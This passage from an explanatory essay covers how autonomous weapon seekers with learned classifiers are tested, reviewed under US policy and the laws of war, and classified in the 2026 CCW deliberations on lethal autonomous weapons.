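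If a seeker fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can find the highest failure rate that would still give the seeker a 5% chance of passing:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a seeker completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%, because a seeker that failed 1% of the time would have a 4.9% chance of passing them all (0.99³⁰⁰). For large numbers of trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

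| Trials, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, testers would need 473 trials in total with no second failure.

The formula applies to any seeker, but its assumptions are easy to violate. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 passes on each of ten captive flights. Passes on the same flight share the weather, the ground and the vehicles, so their results tend to be alike. Statisticians allow for this with an approximate formula:

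effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the number of passes per flight and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With r at 0.5, the 300 passes are worth about 19 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 15%. Consecutive video frames can be even more alike, so a million frames may be worth far fewer than a million independent trials.

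The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the trials. If 270 of the 300 trials took place in summer and 30 in snow, the bound for snow alone is 9.5%. If none took place in fog, the trials provide no bound on the failure rate in fog. If 10% of real attacks happen in untested conditions and the seeker fails in all of them, the overall failure rate could be as high as 10.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%).

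Testers also have to count misses and false alarms separately. Three hundred passes over tanks show how often the seeker misses tanks, but not how often it mistakes buses for targets. Three hundred passes over civilian vehicles without a false alarm could rule out only false-alarm rates above 1%, and a 1% rate may still be too high. In the earlier example of 10 targets among 1,000 vehicles, that rate made slightly more than half of the acceptances wrong. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent passes over civilian vehicles without a false alarm.

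### What carries over to a learned classifier

Projector tests, tower tests, captive flights and live firings work the same way for a seeker that uses a neural network, and the same arithmetic applies to the results. The reasoning that connects those results to the seeker's design is harder to apply to a neural network.

In the hypothetical missile, one line of code containing the number 10 implements the requirement to accept objects 10 degrees warmer than the ground. If the missile attacks something cooler, engineers know to check that line. In a neural network, no single weight corresponds to "tank" or "not a bus". Engineers can trace a requirement to the training images and test results, but not to the part of the software that carries it out.

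Software testers often check that their tests have run every branch of a program. In a rule-based seeker, a branch that never ran is a case nobody tested. A typical neural network runs nearly all of its multiplications on every image, so a tester could report complete coverage after one picture of a tank, with most cases still untested.

The range of conditions is also harder to establish for a network. Developers can find gaps in its training images, as they can in a template library, but only for properties that someone recorded. If the labels give the vehicle type and viewing angle but not the terrain, developers may not notice that all the images of one vehicle come from the same field. The experiments on new backgrounds and angles show how much such a gap can reduce accuracy.

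The effect of a small change is the hardest thing to judge. If engineers lower the heat limit from 10 degrees to 8, only readings between 8 and 10 are classified differently. Retraining a network, however, can change its answer to any image. Suppose the old version gets 500 of 10,000 test images wrong and the new one gets 400 wrong. The new version may have corrected 300 mistakes and made 200 new ones, some of which could involve buses that the old version correctly rejected.

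### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, whose latest public version dates from January 2023, requires realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against enemies who adapt and use practical countermeasures. The tests must include an analysis of unanticipated behaviour. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator for further input.

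For weapons that use AI, Directive 3000.09 also requires testers to verify that the AI is "robust according to design requirements" and can be reprogrammed quickly on new data. If a weapon needs approval by senior officials, they must also confirm before fielding that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

A test against design requirements depends on how they are written, and the directive treats requirements for AI differently. It makes one official responsible for "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements". For AI, it mentions testable requirements for carrying out the department's ethical principles, and leaves guidance on test methods to the chief AI office. Those principles include reliability and traceability, but a tester would still need to turn "reliable" into a measurable limit, such as a maximum false-alarm rate in a specified type of terrain.

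The Department of Defense sets no such number in the directive, which defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This reasonably allows different standards at sea and in a town, but a seeker can comply without any public record of what level the department considered acceptable.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials must check, among other things, that the way the weapon selects and attacks targets accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they must also confirm that a monitoring system will identify changes in the weapon's surroundings, input data and use that could cause failures.

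Semi-autonomous weapons, including many missiles that lock on after launch, are exempt from this senior review, as are some supervised defensive weapons. All of them must still go through the ordinary tests. Officials can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, a gap that Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises. The group also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review.

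A human operator will not necessarily catch what the tests miss. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the United States does not require a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often cite such a requirement. The US directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". If that judgment ends at launch, it is limited by the commander's knowledge of what the weapon will do, and much of that knowledge comes from tests.

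These rules may soon change. A presidential order in June 2026 called for the directive to be updated. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) then asked the defence secretary how he would reduce the risks of any revision that compresses testing. Gallego warns in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) that an enemy could deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". The order also requires annual reviews of the directive, according to CSIS, which could help keep the test rules up to date with the technology or allow officials to loosen them.

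### What a legal weapons review must establish

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to review every new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Department of Defense requires its own legal reviews, including for modifications to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

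A reviewer has to establish that no treaty bans the weapon, that it does not cause unnecessary suffering, and that it is not indiscriminate by nature. A weapon meets the last requirement if a user can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects as the law requires. The reviewer of a rifle needs little information about target recognition, because the soldier who fires it decides whom to shoot. If a seeker selects the target, the reviewer also needs to know what the seeker accepts as a target, how often it is wrong, and in which surroundings.

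The legal scholar Joshua Hughes argues that deep learning makes it harder for weapons reviewers to do their duty, because an algorithm can appear to work as intended when it does not. For example, the most accurate of the eight networks that Li and colleagues tested relied more than the other seven on the ground around the vehicles, but a reviewer who saw only its test score would have no reason to object.

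Hughes accepts that some very narrow uses could comply with the rules on targeting, but concludes that fully autonomous weapons should not use deep learning to recognise targets unless it becomes explainable and able to understand the context of an attack. This is a stricter standard than the one applied to the Skeet, whose heat and laser sensors do not understand context either. Its designers instead limited where and for how long it can search. A reviewer could similarly approve a learned seeker only for use against warships on the open sea, where there are fewer kinds of object that it could confuse with a target.

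That approval would have little value if the armed force later used the same missile in a harbour. A review therefore has to record the conditions the tests covered, and somebody has to tell the people who plan attacks what those conditions were.

### What civil aviation guidance offers

Aviation authorities have faced a similar problem with software. Their usual target for a failure that could destroy an airliner is no more than about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with trials alone would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Authorities therefore also examine how developers wrote the software, including how each part follows from a requirement.

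This does not work well for weights that come from training. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes that developers first define an operational design domain, which lists the conditions in which the system must work and a range for each. They must then show that their data covers those ranges, keep the test data separate from the training data, and test the trained network. They test it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its outputs.

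For a seeker, the list might contain three ranges of viewing angle, four seasons and five kinds of terrain, which makes 60 combinations. If 9,000 of 10,000 test images show flat fields in summer from the same range of angles, the other 59 combinations have about 17 images each on average. Running 300 independent trials for every combination would take 18,000 trials. Engineers can use the list to find such gaps before anyone uses the system, which restores some of what they get from looking through a template library.

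The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, have worked on a process standard for aviation products that contain machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983. It is meant to fit alongside the existing standards for aircraft systems and software. It covers models that developers train and freeze before use, the kind most learned seekers use.

None of this guidance was written for weapons. A pilot or airline can usually keep an aircraft within its approved conditions, but an enemy will try to push a seeker out of them with nets, smoke and decoys. EASA's 2024 paper covers only systems that assist people or work alongside them. Later guidance is meant to cover more independent automation, which is the closest equivalent to a weapon that selects its own targets.

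A list of conditions also covers only what its writers thought to include. They may list snow and steep angles but not tyres on a bomber's wings or a tracked excavator by the road. The guidance helps developers account for known conditions, but a seeker still needs some way to reject objects that nobody listed.

### Ukraine's separate set of hidden vehicles

The developers of Avengers, the Ukrainian military recognition software, check it on a validation set of labelled images that they leave out of training. The set includes camouflaged vehicles and vehicles under netting.

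Difficult images should be scored separately because the overall detection rate can hide a large loss on them. Suppose 5% of the vehicles in a mixed test are under nets. If an update reduces the detection rate for those vehicles from 40% to 10% and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls by only 1.5 percentage points (0.05 × 30). A small improvement on tanks in the open could hide that loss. With a separate set, the developers would see the full 30-point drop.

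CSIS reports that AI software in Ukraine counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. It also warns that recognition models need a constant supply of new battlefield data because the enemy keeps changing its methods. A team can use a validation set like the Avengers one to test whether a model handles decoys and camouflage, and to see when it needs new data, if they keep adding examples of the latest camouflage nets and paint.

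Testing on pictures of hidden military vehicles shows how often the seeker misses a target. To measure false alarms, the team would also need pictures of things the seeker might mistake for military vehicles, such as farm machinery under tarpaulins, parked buses and woodpiles. There is no public account of whether the team has such pictures.

A validation set also becomes less reliable if developers use it too often. A network with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If developers test 20 such networks on the same 300 images, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%, assuming their errors are independent. The network that passes may be no better than the others. Developers who use one set to choose a network therefore need a second set, which they have not looked at, for the final test.

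### When an update needs a new test

According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies often train small networks on small sets of images, partly so they can retrain quickly as the battlefield changes. Testing can easily fall behind. If captive flights provide 20 useful passes a day, a test of 300 passes takes 15 days. A company that retrains its network every week would replace each version before its test was finished.

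The Department of Defense's directive requires appropriate testing of any change made after the first operational tests, to make sure that it has not weakened critical safety features. The department encourages the use of automated tools such as simulation for this. Larger tests may be necessary if the change affects the weapon's operating states or how it moves between them, for example from searching to attacking.

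These triggers do not cover retraining well. New weights can make a seeker accept buses as targets without adding an operating state or changing the steps from search to attack. The directive also requires testers to look for "other relevant changes", so a careful tester would still compare what the old and new versions accept, but the directive does not explicitly require that comparison.

A seeker needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval. It is unclear whether new weights in the same network count as a different algorithm. Officials would have to review a seeker every time somebody added training images if all new weights counted, but a developer could replace the target profile piece by piece under one old approval if none did.

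A more practical approach would match the size of the test to what the change could affect.

| Change | What it could affect | Reasonable test |
|---|---|---|
| Heat limit lowered from 10 to 8 degrees | Objects between the two limits | Examples in that range |
| One template added | Images that the new template matches best | All stored images against the new template |
| Network retrained on more images | Any image | All stored images, then captive flights in the most important conditions |
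| Network moved to a different chip | Mostly images that score near the threshold | All stored images on the new chip |
| Same software sent to a new region | Anything that looks different there | Recordings or captive flights in that region |

The last row involves no change to the software. The Department of Defense accounts for this case by requiring monitoring for changes in the operating environment that call for more tests.

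Testers can quickly check each update on stored images, but small differences are hard to detect. If retraining raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 3%, testers who use separate images for each version need about 3,800 independent pictures of non-targets per version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Testing both versions on the same pictures usually reduces that number, and it also lets testers look at every object that only the new version accepts.

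Waiting for a full test also has a drawback. If the enemy has repainted its vehicles, the old version's tests no longer match the conditions it will face. A commander may then have to choose between the old version, whose thorough tests are out of date, and a new version that has had only limited recent testing. One cautious option is to keep the old version's limits on area and time until the new version has completed captive flights.

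The Air Force's munitions laboratory is also interested in algorithms that train or adapt in real time, according to the Doolittle Institute. If a seeker changed its weights in flight, testers could examine its starting weights and learning procedure before launch, but they could not test the version that selects the target.

### Whether older seekers were tested any better

Nobody ever tested an older seeker exhaustively either, as defenders of learned classifiers can point out. Twenty-two firings cover very few of the combinations of weather, terrain and vehicles that a heat-seeking missile can encounter. The Patriot computer's criteria had passed whatever tests the US Army required, and they still matched a descending Tornado.

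A few tests of a simple rule can support conclusions about many other cases. If a heat limit works correctly at 9 and 11 degrees, an engineer can be fairly confident that it will also work at 5 and 20, because the software only compares two numbers. But a network that recognises a tank in snow and the same tank at dusk may still fail on that tank in snow at dusk, and engineers have no written rule from which to predict the result.

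This advantage shrinks as older seekers become more complicated. The comparison with the heat limit is predictable, but the temperature the sensor measures through smoke is less so. A matcher with 720 templates and a minimum score tuned on recorded data can also produce unexpected false matches. The Doolittle Institute lists a better basic understanding of how algorithms work, and of their limitations, as a research goal for both learned and traditional methods.

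Learned classifiers may also be tested on more data. Developers can run a frozen network on millions of stored frames, while the designers of a 1980s munition had far fewer recordings. Developers could run a modern template matcher on the same frames, so this is mostly an advantage of newer projects over older ones. A learned seeker fielded today may still have much more evidence behind it than a rule-based seeker that has been in service for 30 years.

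No seeker could pass every conceivable test, so demanding this of a network is unreasonable. But a learned seeker has no readable rule to connect the tested cases, so developers need more trials than they would for a simple heat seeker, spread over more conditions, to be equally confident about the next case.

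## Whether the weapon has become a different kind of weapon

Some argue that learned recognition creates a new kind of weapon, and others that it only makes the old kind more accurate. A middle view is that the method does not itself create a new kind of weapon, but allows weapons to be used against new targets and in new places, and that a weapon used in these ways is different.

### The argument for a new kind

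The argument runs as follows:

1. A weapon's kind depends partly on what can set it off and on whether its user can foresee that.
2. People can state a hand-made target profile and check it against the surroundings.
3. Training data fixes a learned profile, and nobody can state that profile in full.
4. A weapon with a learned profile is therefore a different kind of weapon.

The ICRC stresses that the law of war requires the user of an autonomous weapon to assess every possible strike beforehand. The user does not know which object will trigger a strike, so this assessment depends on knowing what the weapon reacts to. If a commander sends a weapon after enemy vehicles without knowing what else could trigger it, the ICRC considers the attack indiscriminate. It compares using a weapon that nobody can understand or predict to "blind firing".

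The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty also provides a precedent for sorting weapons by what triggers them. It bans mines that explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. An anti-vehicle mine may contain the same explosive and a similar fuze, but it belongs to a different legal category. This supports only part of the premise, because the treaty's categories do not depend on how well the user can foresee an explosion.

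The claim about hand-made profiles is true of simple rules, such as limits on heat and length, which an officer can check against a map. But a matcher with 720 templates accepts every reading close enough to any of them, and nobody can describe that set in a sentence. An engineer can still check the library for gaps and identify which template produced a match. This is an advantage over a neural network, but it is too small to support the argument.

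Article 36 and Hughes both doubt that people can find out what triggers a learned classifier. Hughes adds that this makes it harder for operators, commanders and weapons reviewers to carry out their legal duties.

Still, testers can learn much about a profile without stating all of it. If an officer asks whether a seeker will accept a milk tanker, testers can work out the answer from a rule or run pictures of milk tankers through a network. Finding out what else the seeker will accept is much harder. A simple rule gives a usable answer, such as "anything long and hot". With a network, testers can search for false matches, but they cannot know when they have found every kind.

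Users' ability to foresee a weapon's effects also comes in degrees, which makes it an awkward basis for a difference in kind. The ICRC wants to prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. A commander might understand a learned seeker well enough to use it on the open sea but not in a town. Masarik and colleagues' network performs plain template matching before training and becomes harder to explain as training adjusts its weights, but no single adjustment turns it into another kind of weapon. A blurred boundary between explainable and opaque seekers can still be real, but some networks might fall on the same side of it as the templates.

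The ICRC is more worried about weapons that keep learning during an attack, and about complex swarms whose behaviour people can describe only in probabilities. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate what such a swarm would do. Gunners also know only roughly where a shell will land, so uncertainty alone cannot be the objection. But a shell's errors cluster around the aim point, so a gunner can protect bystanders by aiming far enough away from them. A classifier may instead misjudge objects that share some appearance nobody has identified, and those objects could be anywhere in the search area.

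### The argument that the kind is the same

The opposing argument starts from what a weapon does:

1. A weapon's kind depends on what it does between activation and impact.
2. A template seeker and a learned seeker both compare readings with a profile that people fixed before launch, then attack whatever fits.
3. Older profiles also cause mistaken attacks, and the users of older weapons often never see the profiles.
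4. A learned seeker is therefore the same kind of weapon, with a different error rate.

Official definitions, including those of the ICRC and the US Department of Defense, class weapons by function. The ICRC uses function to decide whether a weapon is autonomous, and foreseeability to decide whether anyone may lawfully use it. It can therefore consistently support both the argument that deep learning makes a seeker a different kind of weapon and the argument that it doesn't. US policy similarly puts deep-learning seekers in the same class as rule-based and template-matching ones, but sets extra test requirements for AI.

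What a weapon does also depends on the operator's role, as Kayser and Pletsch's report for PAX shows with the Mini Harpy. If nobody had to approve its attacks, the Mini Harpy would select the target itself, even with the same recognition software.

Sari examines the ordinary meaning of "selection", which requires alternatives, criteria and a choice between the alternatives. People usually give an autonomous weapon a category of target, and the weapon finds a particular object in that category, so neither does all of the selecting. Sari concludes that definitions should focus on how the operator and the system divide the work. If a crew orders a missile to attack tanks within a marked area, the division is the same whether the missile uses templates or a neural network.

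The division looks less equal if it includes the people who designed the seeker. Engineers write the criterion for a rule-based seeker, but for a learned one they choose and label examples, and training derives the criterion. A defender of the first argument could say that a computer has taken over part of target selection before anyone launches the weapon. This shift began long before deep learning, though. Cohen's 1990 account of smart munitions described algorithms that used target data to adjust the thresholds.

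A more serious weakness is that "attacks whatever fits a profile" is broad enough to cover a pressure mine, a Harpy and a drone that hunts trucks. The US directive excludes mines, and the 1997 treaty prohibits some of them, so governments already recognise important differences among weapons that share this function. The fact that two seekers share it does not show that the differences between them are minor.

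Secrecy can keep the users of a rule-based seeker from knowing what it accepts. A crew that drops a CBU-105 probably does not know the heat limits in its Skeets, but somebody at the manufacturer does, and an armed force can demand that information. Nobody could completely describe what a learned seeker accepts, even with access to every file.

### The middle view

The third argument separates the recognition method from what armed forces do with it:

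1. Changing the recognition method does not by itself change a weapon's kind.
2. A weapon is of a different kind if it attacks objects whose appearance does not settle whether they are lawful targets, or if it searches among civilians.
3. Learned recognition makes such targets and places practical.
4. Learned recognition therefore leads to a different kind of weapon, but indirectly.

Sari comes closest to this view, expecting machine learning to spread autonomous attacks to more kinds of targets and places. The ICRC's distinction between military objectives by nature and civilian vehicles that soldiers borrow helps explain why this spread might be a difference in kind. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that has carried soldiers but has returned to civilian use by the time of the strike.

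Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and establishing which particular person or object it is. A commander can decide the legal status of all enemy submarines before launch, but the status of a bus depends on the particular bus, which nobody has identified when the weapon takes off. Better recognition cannot determine that bus's legal status. This is a good reason to treat the bus-hunting weapon as a different kind of weapon, but it applies equally if the seeker uses templates.

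Learned recognition is neither necessary nor sufficient for the new kind of weapon. An army could send an old heat seeker after buses, although it would waste many attacks on other warm objects, and another army could use a learned seeker only against warships. Learned recognition can make such weapons more useful, but the evidence from Ukraine does not show how much of their spread into towns comes from better recognition and how much from jamming or a willingness to accept civilian deaths.

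The same missile could count as a different kind of weapon in a harbour than on the open sea. US policy already makes a similar distinction, since the same homing missile can count as semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on the crew's tactics. A government that regulates weapons has reason to consider how people will use them as well as how they work.

Hughes sets two conditions for using deep learning in fully autonomous targeting, and they support different views. One is that the algorithms be explainable, which fits the argument that a weapon using deep learning is a new kind of weapon. The other is that they understand context, which would also rule out template matchers, since a template of a bus contains no information about who is on board.

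### Three weapons under the three views

Harpy, a drone with a learned tracker, and the newer Molniya differ in both method and task, so each view sorts them differently.

| Weapon | Foreseeability decides | Function decides | Targets and places decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Older kind, if engineers can state its signal limits | Autonomous weapon | Older kind, if it hunts military radars away from civilians |
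| Tracker locked by an operator | Older kind, because the operator sees the target | Not autonomous | No new kind, because a person still chooses each target |
| Molniya that picks an object | New kind, if training fixed its profile | Autonomous, if the software selects the target | New kind, because it searches at petrol stations in a city |

If Harpy's maker replaced its signal library with a neural network but left its targets and search area unchanged, Harpy would remain the same kind of weapon under the functional and middle views. Under the foreseeability view it would become a new kind, even if the people it was used against could not tell the difference.

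The tracker contains a neural network, but it is not a new kind of weapon under any of the three views, so it is a mistake to class every weapon with a neural network as new. The software may switch from tracking a truck to tracking a nearby car, which the operator did not foresee, but a tracker that compares raw pixels can do this too.

The Molniya is harder to classify, because nobody has established what its software did in Zaporizhzhia, and the list of target types in the recovered code does not show what else the drone might attack. It is also a weak example for the middle view, because people chose the petrol station and could have sent a drone there without recognition software. A drone that searches roads for trucks would be a better example, because it needs recognition to find a target whose position nobody knows.

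### Two seekers that accept the same readings

A missile that uses templates and one that uses a trained neural network could have the same sensor, warhead and search limits. Their seekers could also happen to accept exactly the same readings, out of all those the sensor could produce. If both missiles then flew the same route, they would attack the same tank or mistake the same bus for a target.

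On the functional view, the two missiles are the same kind of weapon. They are also the same kind on the middle view, because they can attack the same targets in the same places. On the foreseeability view, the answer depends on what people know. If nobody knows that the profiles match, engineers can explain the template missile's choices better than the network missile's. Once they know, they can use the template library as a description of the network, and the difference disappears even though neither missile has changed.

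This suggests that foreseeability depends on both the weapon and the people who use it. If an army loses the manual for a missile, it may no longer be able to use the missile lawfully, but the missile is still the same kind of weapon. Opacity can therefore matter a great deal in law without creating a new kind of weapon.

A defender of the foreseeability view could reply that nobody could ever know that the profiles matched, because even a small image has far too many possible versions for testers to compare them all. This reply is strong for most trained networks, but not for Masarik and colleagues' network before training, because an engineer can predict its outputs from its templates. Training therefore makes a network hard to foresee, not its layout.

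The defender could also point to later updates. If engineers add a template to one seeker and retrain the other on the same new pictures, the two seekers' profiles will probably diverge, and the effects of retraining will be harder to predict than those of adding a template. That is a good reason to test the two updates differently, but it does not show that the missiles were different kinds of weapon before the updates.

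Now suppose the two seekers are alike only in their error rate, and each would wrongly accept ten of the 1,000 civilian vehicles in an area. The template seeker's ten mistakes are all milk tankers, because they resemble one of its stored vehicles, while the network's ten have nothing in common that anyone can describe. If the commander knows about the milk tankers and waits until they have left, the template seeker's expected mistakes fall from ten to zero. With the network, waiting until half the traffic has gone would still leave about five.

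Here, being able to foresee the errors saves lives even though both seekers had the same accuracy score. But this helps only if the commander learns about the weakness, and the errors of real template matchers seldom follow such a simple pattern. A network would offer the same benefit if testers had traced its mistakes to one type of vehicle.

### What states agreed in 2026

On September 4, 2026, the group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument. According to Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, the text describes a combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and of killing someone in the process, even if no operator steps in.

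This description follows the functional view and does not mention any recognition method. That makes practical sense for a treaty. If the treaty covered only neural networks, a manufacturer could avoid it by building a weapon that used a large template library to attack the same objects.

Before the adoption, the group's chair said that delegations had understood the description to depend on what a system can do, according to a United Nations transcript. The group did not adopt proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. The description still covers a weapon if people give it a class of targets and it determines which objects in that class to attack. The chair contrasted such a class with a particular formation that the personnel had identified themselves. The same description would therefore cover a template-matching seeker and a neural network if both search for any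 tank in an area.

The emphasis on capability matters for drones that can work in more than one way. A Molniya with software that can choose its own target would apparently remain covered on a flight where a person chooses the target. It is less clear whether the drone would be covered if the manufacturer installed such software but disabled automatic selection, because "capable" could refer to the drone as it flies or to what it could do after a small software change.

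Sari also questions why the adopted text requires only that the components operate together, when an earlier draft required them to be "functionally integrated". The chair thought the meaning was much the same, but Sari argues that the new wording could cover looser networks. For example, one drone might detect a vehicle, a distant computer might classify it, and another drone might attack it. A learned classifier could then be part of an autonomous weapon without being on board a munition, and Sari says such components might need a legal weapons review.

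The drafts also cover foreseeability, but as a condition for lawful use. The December 2025 text of the CCW GGE on LAWS would prohibit the use of these weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. Under the same text, states should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters through real-time machine learning. A classifier with frozen weights would meet that second condition, however opaque it was.

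The ICRC's August working paper comments on a July 2026 draft, which added requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Under such rules, states could treat both seekers as the same class of weapon and still demand more evidence for the one that is harder to explain. As far as the ICRC describes it, the draft does not set a measure of explainability, so a manufacturer and a reviewer could disagree about whether a particular network meets the requirement.

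The July draft did less to address the concerns behind the middle view. It dropped the earlier versions' restriction of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, and it did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC asked states to add both limits. They would apply to template seekers and neural networks alike, and would prevent either from attacking civilian buses that soldiers were using.

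Turkey accepted the September text on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations. Its delegation also said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. A government could therefore show its own reviewers how a seeker works without revealing anything about its target profile to anyone else.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the adopted text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, though it thought the text left out some of the progress states had made. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations. The review conference in November did not take up that proposal, and states now have until 2028 to work out a possible accord, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Decisions under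 the convention require consensus, so any one country can block a treaty. The chair called the September description a "working characterization", and states can still change it.
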